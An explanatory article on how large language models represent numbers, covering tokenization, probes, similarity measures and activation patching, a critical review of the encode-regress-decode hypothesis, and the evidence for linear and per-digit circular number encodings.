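# Do large language models reuse one number encoding across numerical tasks?

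## How language models take in numbers, and how their internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Such models add, compare quantities and work out dates, usually without a calculator. The network works only with vectors (lists of numbers), so it has to represent a number in the text, such as 52, as some pattern of activity, which is called the model's number encoding. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, disagree about how far a model uses one encoding for every numerical task and how far each task has its own. To follow the evidence, a reader needs to know how a number gets into a model and what the tools for reading its internal activity can and cannot establish.

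### Tokens

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a vector, called the token's embedding, in a table (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). The ID is only an index. The ID of the token "52" has no connection with the quantity fifty-two, so the model has to learn whatever it represents about that quantity.

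Tokenizers split numbers in different ways. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method for words, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. This method splits numbers inconsistently. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, as Singh and Strouse (2024) note in *Tokenization counts*. Many developers now split numbers by a fixed rule instead. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer versions of Meta's Llama have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models use single digits. Google's Gemma 2 also splits every number into single digits, according to Altıntaş and colleagues. An analysis in *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, with any remaining digits forming a shorter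 token at the end.

| Number | Tokens in Llama 3 | Tokens in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 5, 2 |
| 31458 | 314, 58 | 3, 1, 4, 5, 8 |

Grouping digits from the left makes a token's value depend on how many digits follow it. The token 314 stands for 31,400 in 31458, for 314,000 in 314580, and for 314 when it is alone.

Singh and Strouse measured how grouping digits from the left affects addition. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with seven to nine digits per operand (an operand is a number that goes into a calculation). In 8302080 + 3529456, the operands begin with the tokens 830 and 352, but the answer, 11831536, begins with 118, which covers different decimal places. Commas force the grouping to start from the right, and adding them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators worked about as well,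 while separators placed from the left did not help, so the commas themselves were not the cause. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from problems whose answer was longer than both operands. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of these right, and when its wrong answers had the correct number of digits, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth always wrong. The gap was smaller in the larger models, and all of these models are now old, but errors that start exactly at a token boundary are hard to explain unless the tokens affect the calculation.

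Tokenization also complicates the interpretation of experiments. Gemma's tokenizer puts tens and units in separate tokens, which may be the whole reason if a Gemma model processes them separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) therefore concentrates on models with multi-digit tokens, such as Llama 3. When Llama 3 processes a number digit by digit, the network itself must be separating the digits.

### From embedding to answer

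Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. At each token position the model keeps one vector, which starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In Gemma4-12B, which Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied, the stack has 48 layers and the vector has 3,840 entries. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer makes two additions:

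h ← h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention carries information from one position to another. At the equals sign of "17 + 35 =", it can form a weighted sum of information from the positions of both operands and add that sum to the residual stream. In models that write text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If 31458 is split into the tokens 314 and 58, the model has no access to the 58 at the position of 314, so it can represent the whole value only at the last token or later. Juan and colleagues therefore record activity at the final token whenever an element of the prompt spans several tokens.

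The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give its form in Llama-3.1-8B:

MLP(h) = (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h) W_down

Each neuron in this layer takes two weighted sums of the entries of h. It passes one sum through SiLU, a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, and multiplies the result by the other sum (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry). The neuron then adds its fixed output vector, scaled by this product, to the residual stream. This lets it multiply two quantities from the stream, which a plain weighted sum cannot do.

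After the last layer, the model scores the vector at the final position against a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again. The directions that decide between digit tokens are called the readout directions. Llama 3 can write the answer 52 in one step. Gemma has to write 5 and then 2, and while it writes the 2, attention can use any information that earlier steps stored at earlier positions.

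### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property out of internal activity. To look for a number's value y, they run the language model on many prompts where they know y, save the vector h at a chosen layer and position, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b ≈ y

If the fit also holds for prompts not used in the fitting, the vector contains the value in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The target can also be a single digit, or a sine or cosine of the number.

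Probes can show when information becomes available. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) probed models as they began to write a three-digit sum. In Llama 3, which has to write all three digits as one token, the probes recovered every digit with high accuracy. In Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, the probes recovered only the hundreds digit well, and accuracy on the units digit stayed below 0.24 in all layers. The paper takes this as evidence that these two models ignore the units when they write the hundreds. That may be right, but a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different kind of probe might succeed on the same vectors.

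A successful probe shows that information is present in the residual stream, but not that any later layer uses it. Feucht and colleagues note that probes do not always find features with a causal role, and Juan and colleagues found an example. Their probes decoded the result of a calculation well at several positions in the prompt, but altering the activity affected the answer most at the last position before the model starts to write, so probe accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to where to intervene.

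### Similarity measures

A probe examines one setting at a time, unless researchers train it on one task and test it on another. Similarity measures compare two settings directly. Suppose a model represents the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting and again in sentences about multiplication. Each setting gives nine vectors, one per number, and a similarity measure shows how closely the arrangements of the two sets match.

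Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between the vectors for every pair of numbers in one setting, does the same in another setting, and correlates the two lists of distances. The score is high if, for example, 3 is close to 4 and far from 9 in both settings, and the other distances also follow a similar pattern.

Procrustes analysis tries to lay one arrangement on top of the other. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, use it on the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples." With the vectors of one task as the rows of X and those of the other as the rows of Y, the method looks for the scale s, rotation Q and shift t that leave the smallest mismatch:

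M² = min ‖sXQ + 1tᵀ − Y‖²

The remainder M² is the Procrustes disparity. The 1 is a column of ones, which applies the same shift to every number. Q can be a rotation or a reflection.

Canonical correlation analysis is more permissive. It finds a weighted sum of the first task's vector entries and a weighted sum of the second task's that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations. Because the weights are free, one task's arrangement can be a stretched or sheared copy of the other's and still get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues use a version called SVCCA, which first reduces each task's vectors to their main directions of variation.

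None of these measures can show that two tasks use the same directions. A rotation Q leaves every distance unchanged, ‖Qx − Qy‖ = ‖x − y‖, so representational similarity analysis gives the same result whether or not one task's vectors are rotated relative to the other's. Procrustes analysis fits and removes the rotation, and canonical correlation absorbs it into the weights. For example, if a model represents the number n as (n, 0) in task A and as (0, n) in task B, all three measures indicate perfect agreement, but a probe for task A, which reads the first entry, returns zero for every number in task B.

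Two tasks have shared directions if a probe or intervention from one works unchanged in the other. They have shared geometry if their number representations have the same arrangement but lie along different directions, so a probe or intervention transfers only after a fitted rotation or other linear map. A later layer that reads numbers along fixed directions could be reused for both tasks if they share directions, but if they share only geometry, the model would first have to transform the vectors from one task to match the other.

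Some measures do depend on direction. Hu and colleagues also compute one of these, subspace overlap, which is the share of the variation in task B that falls along the main directions of task A. It is zero in the example with two entries.

Juan and colleagues stress a separate problem with late layers. When a model is about to produce the digit 5 in two different tasks, its vectors near the output will be similar simply because the same token comes next. A high score in these layers may therefore reflect the shared vocabulary of digits rather than a shared representation of quantity.

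### Patching

Patching tests whether the model uses the information that a probe or a similarity measure has detected. Researchers run the model on a base prompt and on a donor prompt, copy some of the donor's internal activity into the base run, and let the base run continue. If the base is 17 + 14 and the donor is 17 + 35, copying the donor's encoding of the result should change the model's answer from 31 to 52.

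Replacing the entire vector at a position is a blunt test, because it carries over everything stored there. Researchers therefore often swap only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace, a small set of directions:

h′ = h_base + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh_base)

The matrix R has one row for each entry of the residual stream and k columns, which are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Rᵀh gives the k coordinates of a vector h within the subspace. The formula takes the difference between the donor's coordinates and the base's, converts it back into a vector the size of the residual stream, and adds it to the base vector. The part of the base vector perpendicular to the subspace stays the same.

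As an example, consider vectors with two entries and a single direction R = (0.6, 0.8). A base vector (3, 4) has coordinate 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and a donor vector (10, 5) has coordinate 10. The patched vector is (3, 4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), which has coordinate 10. Both entries changed because the quantity was spread over both. Swapping either entry alone would have given the wrong coordinate.

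The hard part is finding R. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to do this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first writes down a simple account of the task with named variables, such as "month, offset, resulting month", and picks one variable to look for. That account predicts the answer for every combination of base and donor. The search patches many pairs with the current R, measures the probability the model gives the predicted answer, and adjusts R by gradient descent to raise that probability. The language model's weights stay frozen, so only the choice of directions changes. The researcher also fixes k in advance, often after trying several values. Juan and colleagues compared 16, 22 and 32 directions and chose 22, the smallest number that kept at least 90% of the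 effect of 32 in all their settings.

The score for such an experiment is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues illustrate it with months. The base prompt is a question about which month comes two months after April, and the donor prompt is a question about which month comes six months after October. Without a patch, the answers are June and April. The patch should transfer only the starting month, so if it succeeds, the model answers the base prompt with December, two months after October. December differs from both original answers, so the model cannot have copied it from either. For models that write digit by digit, Juan and colleagues use a stricter score that requires the model to write the complete target number by itself after the patch.

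A subspace is causal if such swaps change the answer as predicted. To test directly whether two tasks share directions, researchers learn R in task A and use it, unchanged, to swap activity between two prompts of task B. In the earlier example, where task A used the first entry and task B the second, this swap would do nothing, because every vector in task B has a zero in the first entry. Juan and colleagues measure real cases on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect of task B's own learned subspace.

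High accuracy can also be misleading, because a search over directions can exploit chance patterns. Geiger and colleagues showed this with untrained networks that performed at chance. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the layer was far larger than the input. Testing on new pairs of prompts and comparing the results with random subspaces help guard against this.

A subtler problem appeared in one of their experiments, on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. The search found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "this word implies that word", with an accuracy of 1.00. But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, and the swap had moved both. Similarly, in arithmetic, a subspace that holds 17 and 35 separately would pass a test for the sum 52 if later layers add them.

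## The hypothesis that models encode, compute and decode, and the guess about reuse

The idea that language models learn one number encoding and reuse it comes from experiments on networks far smaller than any commercial model. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained transformers on binary addition and multiplication and studied how they reached their answers. They concluded that the networks turn the input tokens into internal values, compute with those values, and turn the result back into tokens. They also guessed which of these steps large models share between tasks.

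### The networks and their tasks

Their main network has 701,000 parameters (adjustable weights), while large language models have billions. It follows the original transformer design, with two stacks of six layers. The first stack, called the encoder, processes the problem. The second, called the decoder, writes the answer token by token while attending to the encoder's output. Despite these names, the hypothesis does not assign the encoding of numbers to the first stack and the decoding to the second.

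Each problem consists of two operands from 0 to 127 and an operator. Each operand is written as seven bits, lowest bit first. Answers have eight bits for addition and fourteen for multiplication. Every bit is a separate token, so no single token carries the value of an operand.

Problems that look alike can have very different answers. Written in binary with the lowest bit first, 126 is 0111111 and 127 is 1111111, so the problems 1 + 126 and 1 + 127 differ in one bit. Their answers, 11111110 and 00000001, differ in all eight. A network that blended the answers to similar-looking problems would often be wrong.

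Maltoni and Ferrara trained one network on addition and another on multiplication. Each operation has 16,384 possible problems, and each network trained on a random three quarters of them and was tested on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if every bit was correct. The addition network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 passes through the training problems, and the multiplication network reached 98.9% in about 250.

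As a control, they trained the same kind of network on the addition problems but replaced the answers with random eight-bit strings. No rule connects these problems with their answers, so the network could only memorize them. After 1,000 passes it reproduced 87.8% of the training answers, and its accuracy on new problems never rose. Memorizing was therefore much slower than learning to add. Together with the first two networks' high scores on unseen problems, this makes it very unlikely that they had memorized their answers, but it doesn't show what method they used instead.

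### Two accounts of the method

Maltoni and Ferrara considered two possibilities. One, which they call symbolic manipulation, is that the network uses the column method children learn for decimal numbers. It would add the bits at each position, write one bit and carry the other. To multiply, it would add shifted copies of the first operand.

They favoured the other possibility, which they call encoding-regression-decoding. First, the network encodes the operands A and B as vectors v_A and v_B that represent their values. Then it computes a vector for the result:

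v_R = regress(v_A, v_B)

Finally, the model decodes v_R into bits. Regression means fitting a function to numerical examples, and the regressor is the part of the network that has learned this function. The regressor only approximates the function, so it should do worse on ranges that its training examples did not cover.

The authors call this formula an oversimplification, because the network writes its answer one bit at a time. In an appendix they give the regressor two more inputs, the position i of the next bit and a vector c that represents the bits written so far:

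v_next = regress(v_A, v_B, i, c)

This version is hard to tell apart from the column method. The next bit of a sum depends only on the two operand bits at that position and the carry, which can be worked out from the operand bits and output bit at the previous position. For example, if the previous operand bits were 1 and 0 and the network wrote 0, a carry must have come in, and 1 + 0 + 1 produces another carry. A regressor could learn this rule from five bits without representing the value of either operand. Maltoni and Ferrara found that training took much longer when the answer began with the highest bit, but we would expect this under both the column method and their extended formula.

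### What happened on held-out problems

To distinguish the accounts, the researchers repeated the training with two other sets of 4,096 test problems. One set contained the problems that differed from a chosen bit pattern in the fewest bits. The other contained all problems in which both operands lie between 32 and 95, a solid block in the middle of the range. They also ran the tests on nanoGPT, a single-stack transformer with 298,000 parameters whose design is closer to that of current language models.

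| Test problems | Main network, addition | Main network, multiplication | nanoGPT, addition | nanoGPT, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | about 100% |
| Close in tokens | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Close in value | 93.7% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 80.6% |

Withholding a block of similar bit patterns from training made almost no difference to accuracy, while withholding a block of values lowered it in every case. Maltoni and Ferrara take this as support for regression. They argue that problems with similar bit patterns are scattered once the network has encoded them as values, so the regressor still has training examples near each of them, whereas withholding the values from 32 to 95 leaves a gap in the training examples.

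However, the block also leaves a gap in the bit patterns. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose top two bits differ (01 for 32 to 63, 10 for 64 to 95), so leaving out every problem with both operands in this range removes four of the sixteen combinations of the operands' top two bits. A network that had learned the carry rule perfectly would still solve these problems. One that had learned the seventh bit of the sum from combinations of the top bits would have seen no examples of those four combinations, and would fail on the same problems as a regressor. The set chosen by bit pattern leaves no such gap, since every combination of any four input bits still occurs in the training data. An imperfect version of the column method could therefore produce the same results for addition. Knowing which bits were wrong would help decide between the accounts, but accuracy on whole answers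 does not show this.

### What the distances between vectors show

The authors also looked inside the networks, using a method close to the representational similarity analysis described above. They took the 128 problems in which both operands are equal, such as 5 + 5 and 9 + 9, so that a single number gives the size of each problem. For every pair of problems, they measured how many bits differ between one problem's operand and the other's (two for 5 and 9), how far apart those operands are in value (four), and how far apart the network's vectors are at each layer. Each vector joins the activity at all token positions into one list. They then correlated the vector distances with the other two measures.

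In the first stack, distances between vectors followed the bit patterns throughout, which suggests the stack did little computation. Removing its attention and MLP layers slowed training, but the network still learned both tasks. The second stack behaved differently, as these correlations show. For multiplication, the authors also measured distances between the results.

| Layer of the second stack | Addition, bit patterns | Addition, values | Multiplication, operand values | Multiplication, result values |
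|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.246 | 0.530 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.740 | 0.561 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.889 | 0.620 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.651 | 0.498 |
| 5 | 0.805 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.541 |
| 6 | 0.962 | 0.450 | 0.489 | 0.546 |

In the addition network, vectors followed bit patterns in the first and last layers and values in the middle layers, as we would expect from encoding, regression and decoding.

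But the problems have the form A + A, which makes it hard to tell whether the network represents the operands or the result. The result is 2A, so distances between results are exactly twice the distances between operands, and both give the same correlation. The bits of 2A are the bits of A shifted by one place, so the bit patterns cannot distinguish them either. The value of 0.889 at layer 3 could mean that the network has encoded the operands, that it has already computed the sum, or both.

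Multiplication separates operand values from result values, because the result is A². The correlation with operand values is higher in layers 1 to 5, and the correlation with result values overtakes it in layer 6. That order fits the hypothesis, but the correlations are modest, and numbers that are far apart usually have squares that are far apart too. The authors found the rise and fall less clear than in addition. They suggest that the network approximates multiplication with separate linear pieces for different ranges, which would distort distances across the whole range. That may be so, but this explanation means that a weak correlation can no longer count against the hypothesis.

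### Removing the value of the result

To check whether the network uses this information, Maltoni and Ferrara ran an intervention called amnesic probing on the addition network. They fitted a linear probe that recovered the sum from the vectors at layer 3 with a typical error of 0.28, on sums from 0 to 254. Then they deleted the direction that the probe had used. For a probe direction w of length one, the new vector is

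h′ = h − (w · h)w

They repeated this once to remove more of the information, then ran the rest of the network on the altered vectors. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%, but it stayed at 100% when they removed the same number of random directions instead.

The network clearly depended on something in the directions they removed. The random control shows that a deletion of this size need not do damage, although random directions usually carry little information of any kind. What the deleted directions contained is less clear. A number is a weighted sum of its bits:

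X + Y = r₀ + 2r₁ + 4r₂ + … + 128r₇

A linear probe can therefore recover the sum from vectors that hold the bits separately, even if the network never represents the sum as one quantity. The vectors here join all positions in the second stack, including those where the network receives the earlier bits of its own answer. Deleting the probe's directions could have broken the network by damaging information about the bits.

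The deletion also targeted the result rather than the operands, so it is evidence about what the regressor produces, or what the decoding step receives. The evidence for the claim that networks encode operands by value comes from the held-out problems and the distances.

### The case for symbol manipulation

Maltoni and Ferrara discuss several findings by others that seem to favour the column method. The most direct come from *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, in which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on three-digit decimal addition. The network needed only 2,000 examples to reach 100% accuracy when the training examples included a scratchpad, a written record of each digit sum and carry. It needed more than twice as many when the examples had no scratchpad but gave the answer digits in reverse order. This might mean that the network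 was learning to imitate the written steps.

In reply, Maltoni and Ferrara point out that the network could usually learn the same task without a scratchpad, or with a wrong one. When Lee and colleagues replaced the digit sums and carries with random values but left the final answers correct, the network still reached full accuracy given enough examples. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that a regressor could use the extra tokens as additional input. So a network does not need correct written steps, but it could still be working digit by digit internally.

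They also note that scratchpads helped little with sine and square root, and that networks learned these functions more easily than multiplication. This makes sense if the network is a regressor, because sine is smooth and takes one input, while computing it step by step is complicated. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues' networks scored 35% on sine, 20% on square root and 5% on multiplication, but they had trained on 10,000 examples each of sine and square root and only 3,000 of multiplication. Lee and colleagues explain the scratchpads' weak effect differently, saying that the written steps for sine and square root involve powers and division and so may be no easier than the original problem.

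Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to explain as regression on whole values. They replaced the first two digits of the answer with random digits and had networks trained on addition write the third. With the digits in reverse order, the third digit was right in 81% of cases and never off by more than one. A network that adds the digits at each position and sometimes gets the carry wrong would make exactly these errors. Maltoni and Ferrara's extended formula could account for this result, since it includes the position and the earlier output, but regression would then no longer be clearly different from the column method.

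For multiplication, they thought the column method was too hard to be a likely solution. Yet *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) split multiplying a long number by a single digit into subtasks, some involving carries, and tracked a transformer's errors on each during training. The errors fell on one subtask after another, starting with the basic subtask that the others depend on. This suggests that small transformers can build multiplication from such parts, although a model using another method might also learn the easier subtasks first.

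Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with sines and cosines. This could count as an algorithm, but Maltoni and Ferrara consider it a numerical approximation because the learned weights work for only one modulus, whereas a symbolic procedure would work for any. Nikankin et al. (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, offer a third explanation besides regression and the column method. They attribute arithmetic in several language models to a collection of simple heuristics, such as neurons that respond when an operand falls within a certain range.

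### The guess about reuse

Maltoni and Ferrara describe their extension to large models as speculative. They guess that these models learn to encode and decode numbers once and reuse that ability across numerical tasks, "whereas a specific regressor is learned for each task." The journal version, *Arithmetic with language models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2024), uses the same wording.

The guess predicts that models compute addition and multiplication separately, so finding separate circuits for them would support it. People sometimes treat such circuits as evidence against the guess because they take it to mean that one mechanism handles all arithmetic. Finding one mechanism for both operations would actually contradict part of the guess.

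The experiments do not test the guess about reuse, because the addition and multiplication networks had separate weights and could not reuse anything from each other. A test needs one network that performs several tasks.

Lee and colleagues trained such a network on addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and square root together. Compared with networks trained on one task each, its accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 4.6% to 14.3% on multiplication and from 19.9% to 27.4% on square root. It rose slightly on addition, fell from 80.0% to 72.8% on subtraction, and barely changed on sine. A shared number encoding could explain the gains. But the joint network also saw many more examples in total and may simply have learned the format of the problems better, so accuracy alone can't show what the tasks shared.

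In some experiments, the architecture determines part of the answer in advance. The transformer in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) learns x + y, x · y and x² + y² modulo 97 at the same time. Its input contains only x and y, and three separate output layers produce the three answers from the same internal vector. The number encoding is therefore the same for all three tasks, and the final output step is different for each, whatever the network learns. In a language model, by contrast, the prompt names the task, so the encoding could differ between tasks, and all answers go through the same output layer.

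### Four claims to check

The guess combines four claims, and each could be true or false independently of some of the others.

The first claim is that a model encodes operands the same way in different tasks. This is partly true by design, because all tasks use the same embedding table. In models that process text from left to right, the activity at 17 is also identical in "17 + 35" and "17 × 35", because the operator comes later. The claim is therefore informative about learning only where the model already has information about the task, such as at the second operand or after a prompt that begins with "Multiply".

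"Alike" can mean shared directions or shared geometry. In the earlier example, a model stores n as (n, 0) in task A and as (0, n) in task B. Maltoni and Ferrara's distance measure would give a perfect match, but a regressor that reads the first entry would work only in task A. Shared geometry is therefore weak evidence that a model learned its encoding once. It could have learned the same arrangement twice, because the relations between numbers are the same in both tasks. Even two separate networks could have matching geometry, although they cannot reuse each other's encodings.

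Geometry can also differ between tasks. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks on one counting task each. In one task, the network is shown 1 to 20 objects and has to produce the same number of responses. In others, it has to produce the count modulo 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant's method fits a rotation for each of two networks, copies part of the rotated activity from one into the other, and checks whether the second network's output changes as it should. Grant found that recurrent networks, which update one internal state as they process each token, can encode numbers differently depending on the task. However, nothing in their training pushes separate networks toward the same encoding, and a single network with limited capacity might gain from sharing one across tasks.

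The second claim is that the model uses the common encoding when it computes. A probe that works in two tasks would support the first claim, but testing the second requires a patch across tasks. For example, a researcher could find the causal subspace for an operand in addition problems and use it to change the 3 in 3 × 6 to a 4. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 18 to 24. If the patch works only after a fitted rotation, researchers would still have to find the part of the model that performs the conversion.

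According to the third claim, each task has its own regressor, so disabling the components that compute products should leave sums intact. The claim is less obvious for related tasks. Since a − b equals a + (−b), a model could subtract by negating one operand and reusing its components for addition. The guess includes no criterion for how different two tasks must be to count as separate, so evidence that addition and subtraction share a regressor would weaken it less than evidence that addition and multiplication do.

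The fourth claim is that tasks share the decoding step. Part of this sharing is also by design, because every answer passes through the same output layer and the same stored token vectors. It remains open whether the earlier layers use the same process across tasks to turn a result's value into activity along the readout directions. To test this, a researcher could take the internal result of a multiplication, such as 24, and insert it into an addition problem after the model has computed the sum. If both tasks share the decoding step, the model should write 24.

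## What the encoding of a single number looks like

To find out whether two tasks share a number encoding, researchers need to know what the encoding looks like. They have described it in four ways: as a position on a line, as one circle for each decimal digit, as a sum of waves, and as a helix, which combines a line with circles. These descriptions overlap considerably, but they lead to different predictions about which probes should recover a number exactly and which changes to the model's internal activity should change its answer.

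### Magnitude along a line

The simplest possibility is that a model represents a number's size along one direction, with larger numbers further along it. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, looked for information about size in the older systems word2vec and GloVe, which store one fixed vector per word, and ELMo and BERT, which compute vectors from text. For each range of integers, they trained a small neural network on 80% of the integers to predict a number from its vector, then tested it on the rest. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error).

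| Source of the vectors | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 29.9 | 292.9 | 2,882.6 |
| word2vec | 2.3 | 18.8 | 333.5 |
| GloVe | 2.2 | 13.8 | 174.2 |
| ELMo | 2.4 | 13.5 | 62.2 |
| BERT | 3.2 | 29.0 | 431.8 |
| Untrained character network | 2.6 | 9.7 | 44.4 |

The trained vectors clearly contain information about a number's size. But the network in the last row, which has random weights and reads a number character by character, matched the trained systems on small ranges and beat them on larger ones. A number's digits determine its value, so a probe can learn to compute the value from any vector that preserves the digits. A successful value probe therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about quantity.

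A plain weighted sum also worked on short ranges, but on 0 to 999 its typical error with GloVe was 23.3, compared with 13.8 for the small network. Probes trained on numbers from −500 to 500 failed outside that range. With BERT's vectors, for instance, they usually predicted a value near the top of the training range. This failure is partly due to the probes, since neural networks often extrapolate badly. When Wallace and colleagues gave the probe the logarithm of the number instead of the vector, its typical error on 0 to 9,999 was still 275.5.

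In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. They wrote 9,000 addition questions with operands of two to ten digits, 1,000 for each length, and fitted a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number.

In every layer, the probe's predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true value.

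These two results are compatible because the numbers cover a wide range. Their log₂ values run from about 3 to 33, and a 1% error in x changes log₂ x by only 0.014. In a dataset like this one, a probe that recovered only a number's length would have an R² (the share of the variation in log₂ x that its predictions account for) of about 0.99, although it could not distinguish 2,000 from 9,000. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions fell into bands by length, but by layer 10 they followed the values closely, so the middle layers contain more than the length.

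Zhu and colleagues used logarithms because ordinary regression is unstable over such a wide range, so the experiment does not show that the model's scale is logarithmic. They concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly linear because probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did no better than linear ones.

To find out whether the model uses this direction, they changed the activity of Mistral 7B while it answered four-digit additions. They took the probe for the answer, scaled its weights to a vector d of length one, and pushed the residual stream along it:

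h′ = h + 2d

A trial counted as a success if the answer became larger. Intervening on the direction in layers 14 to 19 succeeded in 73% of trials, far more often than a control that only stretched the existing vector. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. The direction clearly affects the size of the answer, but a test that accepts any larger number can't show that the model reads an exact value from the direction.

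Another of their experiments is evidence against a single value direction for operands. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, and a probe at each digit can recover the value of the digits so far, so the activity at the 7 in 5678 + 1234 contains information about 567. Zhu and colleagues replaced that activity with activity from a run in which the first operand was 9999, where the digits so far make 999. If later layers used the value 999, the operand should have become 9998. Instead, the answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if the operand were 5698. Replacing the activity at any of the four digits changed only that digit of the operand, so the model seems to take one digit from each position rather than using the value of the digits so far. This could simply be a result of Mistral's tokenizer.

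### One circle for each decimal digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. Levy and Geva would expect small disturbances to produce answers slightly too high or too low if a model added by combining positions on a line, as in Maltoni and Ferrara's account, where a regressor computes with values. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 additions of seven numbers, with sums below 1,000, and most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

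They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model encoded numbers along a line, pairs that differ in their hundreds would be furthest apart and should be the easiest to compare, yet it made the most errors on them.

These errors suggested that the model represents digits separately. To check, Levy and Geva trained circular probes, which place the ten possible values of a digit t at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock:

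circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

The digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, so 0 is at 0 degrees, 1 at 36 degrees and 7 at 252 degrees, and 9 is next to 0. For each digit position, a probe is trained to compute two weighted sums of the model's activity that come as close as possible to the digit's coordinates on the circle. The angle of the resulting point gives the digit. The researchers fed numbers below about 2,000 to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B without any surrounding text, trained the probes on 1,800 of them and tested them on the other 200.

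They repeated this for other number bases by replacing the 10 in the formula. The table gives the share of test numbers for which the probes recovered every digit, averaged over all but the first few layers.

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

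The comparison slightly disadvantages small bases, because a number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2 and the probes must get all of them right. But it has only three digits in base 13, and the probes still nearly always failed. In base 2,000 every number is a single digit, so this row tests whether one large circle encodes the whole value. In Mistral's best layer, the base-10 probes recovered every test number. The good result for Llama is more surprising, because Llama has a single token for 375 and so has to learn that the number contains a 3, a 7 and a 5.

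Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, flipped the signs of both coordinates of one digit. This moves the digit halfway around its circle, which adds 5 and drops any carry, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote the exact intended number in 15% of cases for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units. In about half of all cases, the result was close, meaning roughly that the changed digit was off by at most one. An equivalent change along a linear probe's direction produced the exact number less than 1% of the time.

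The circles therefore affect the output in a way that the line does not. But the edit missed its exact target in at least 85% of cases, so the model must use more than the two coordinates per digit. Levy and Geva suggest that other representations may exist alongside the circles, or that some information may have moved to later positions before layer 3.

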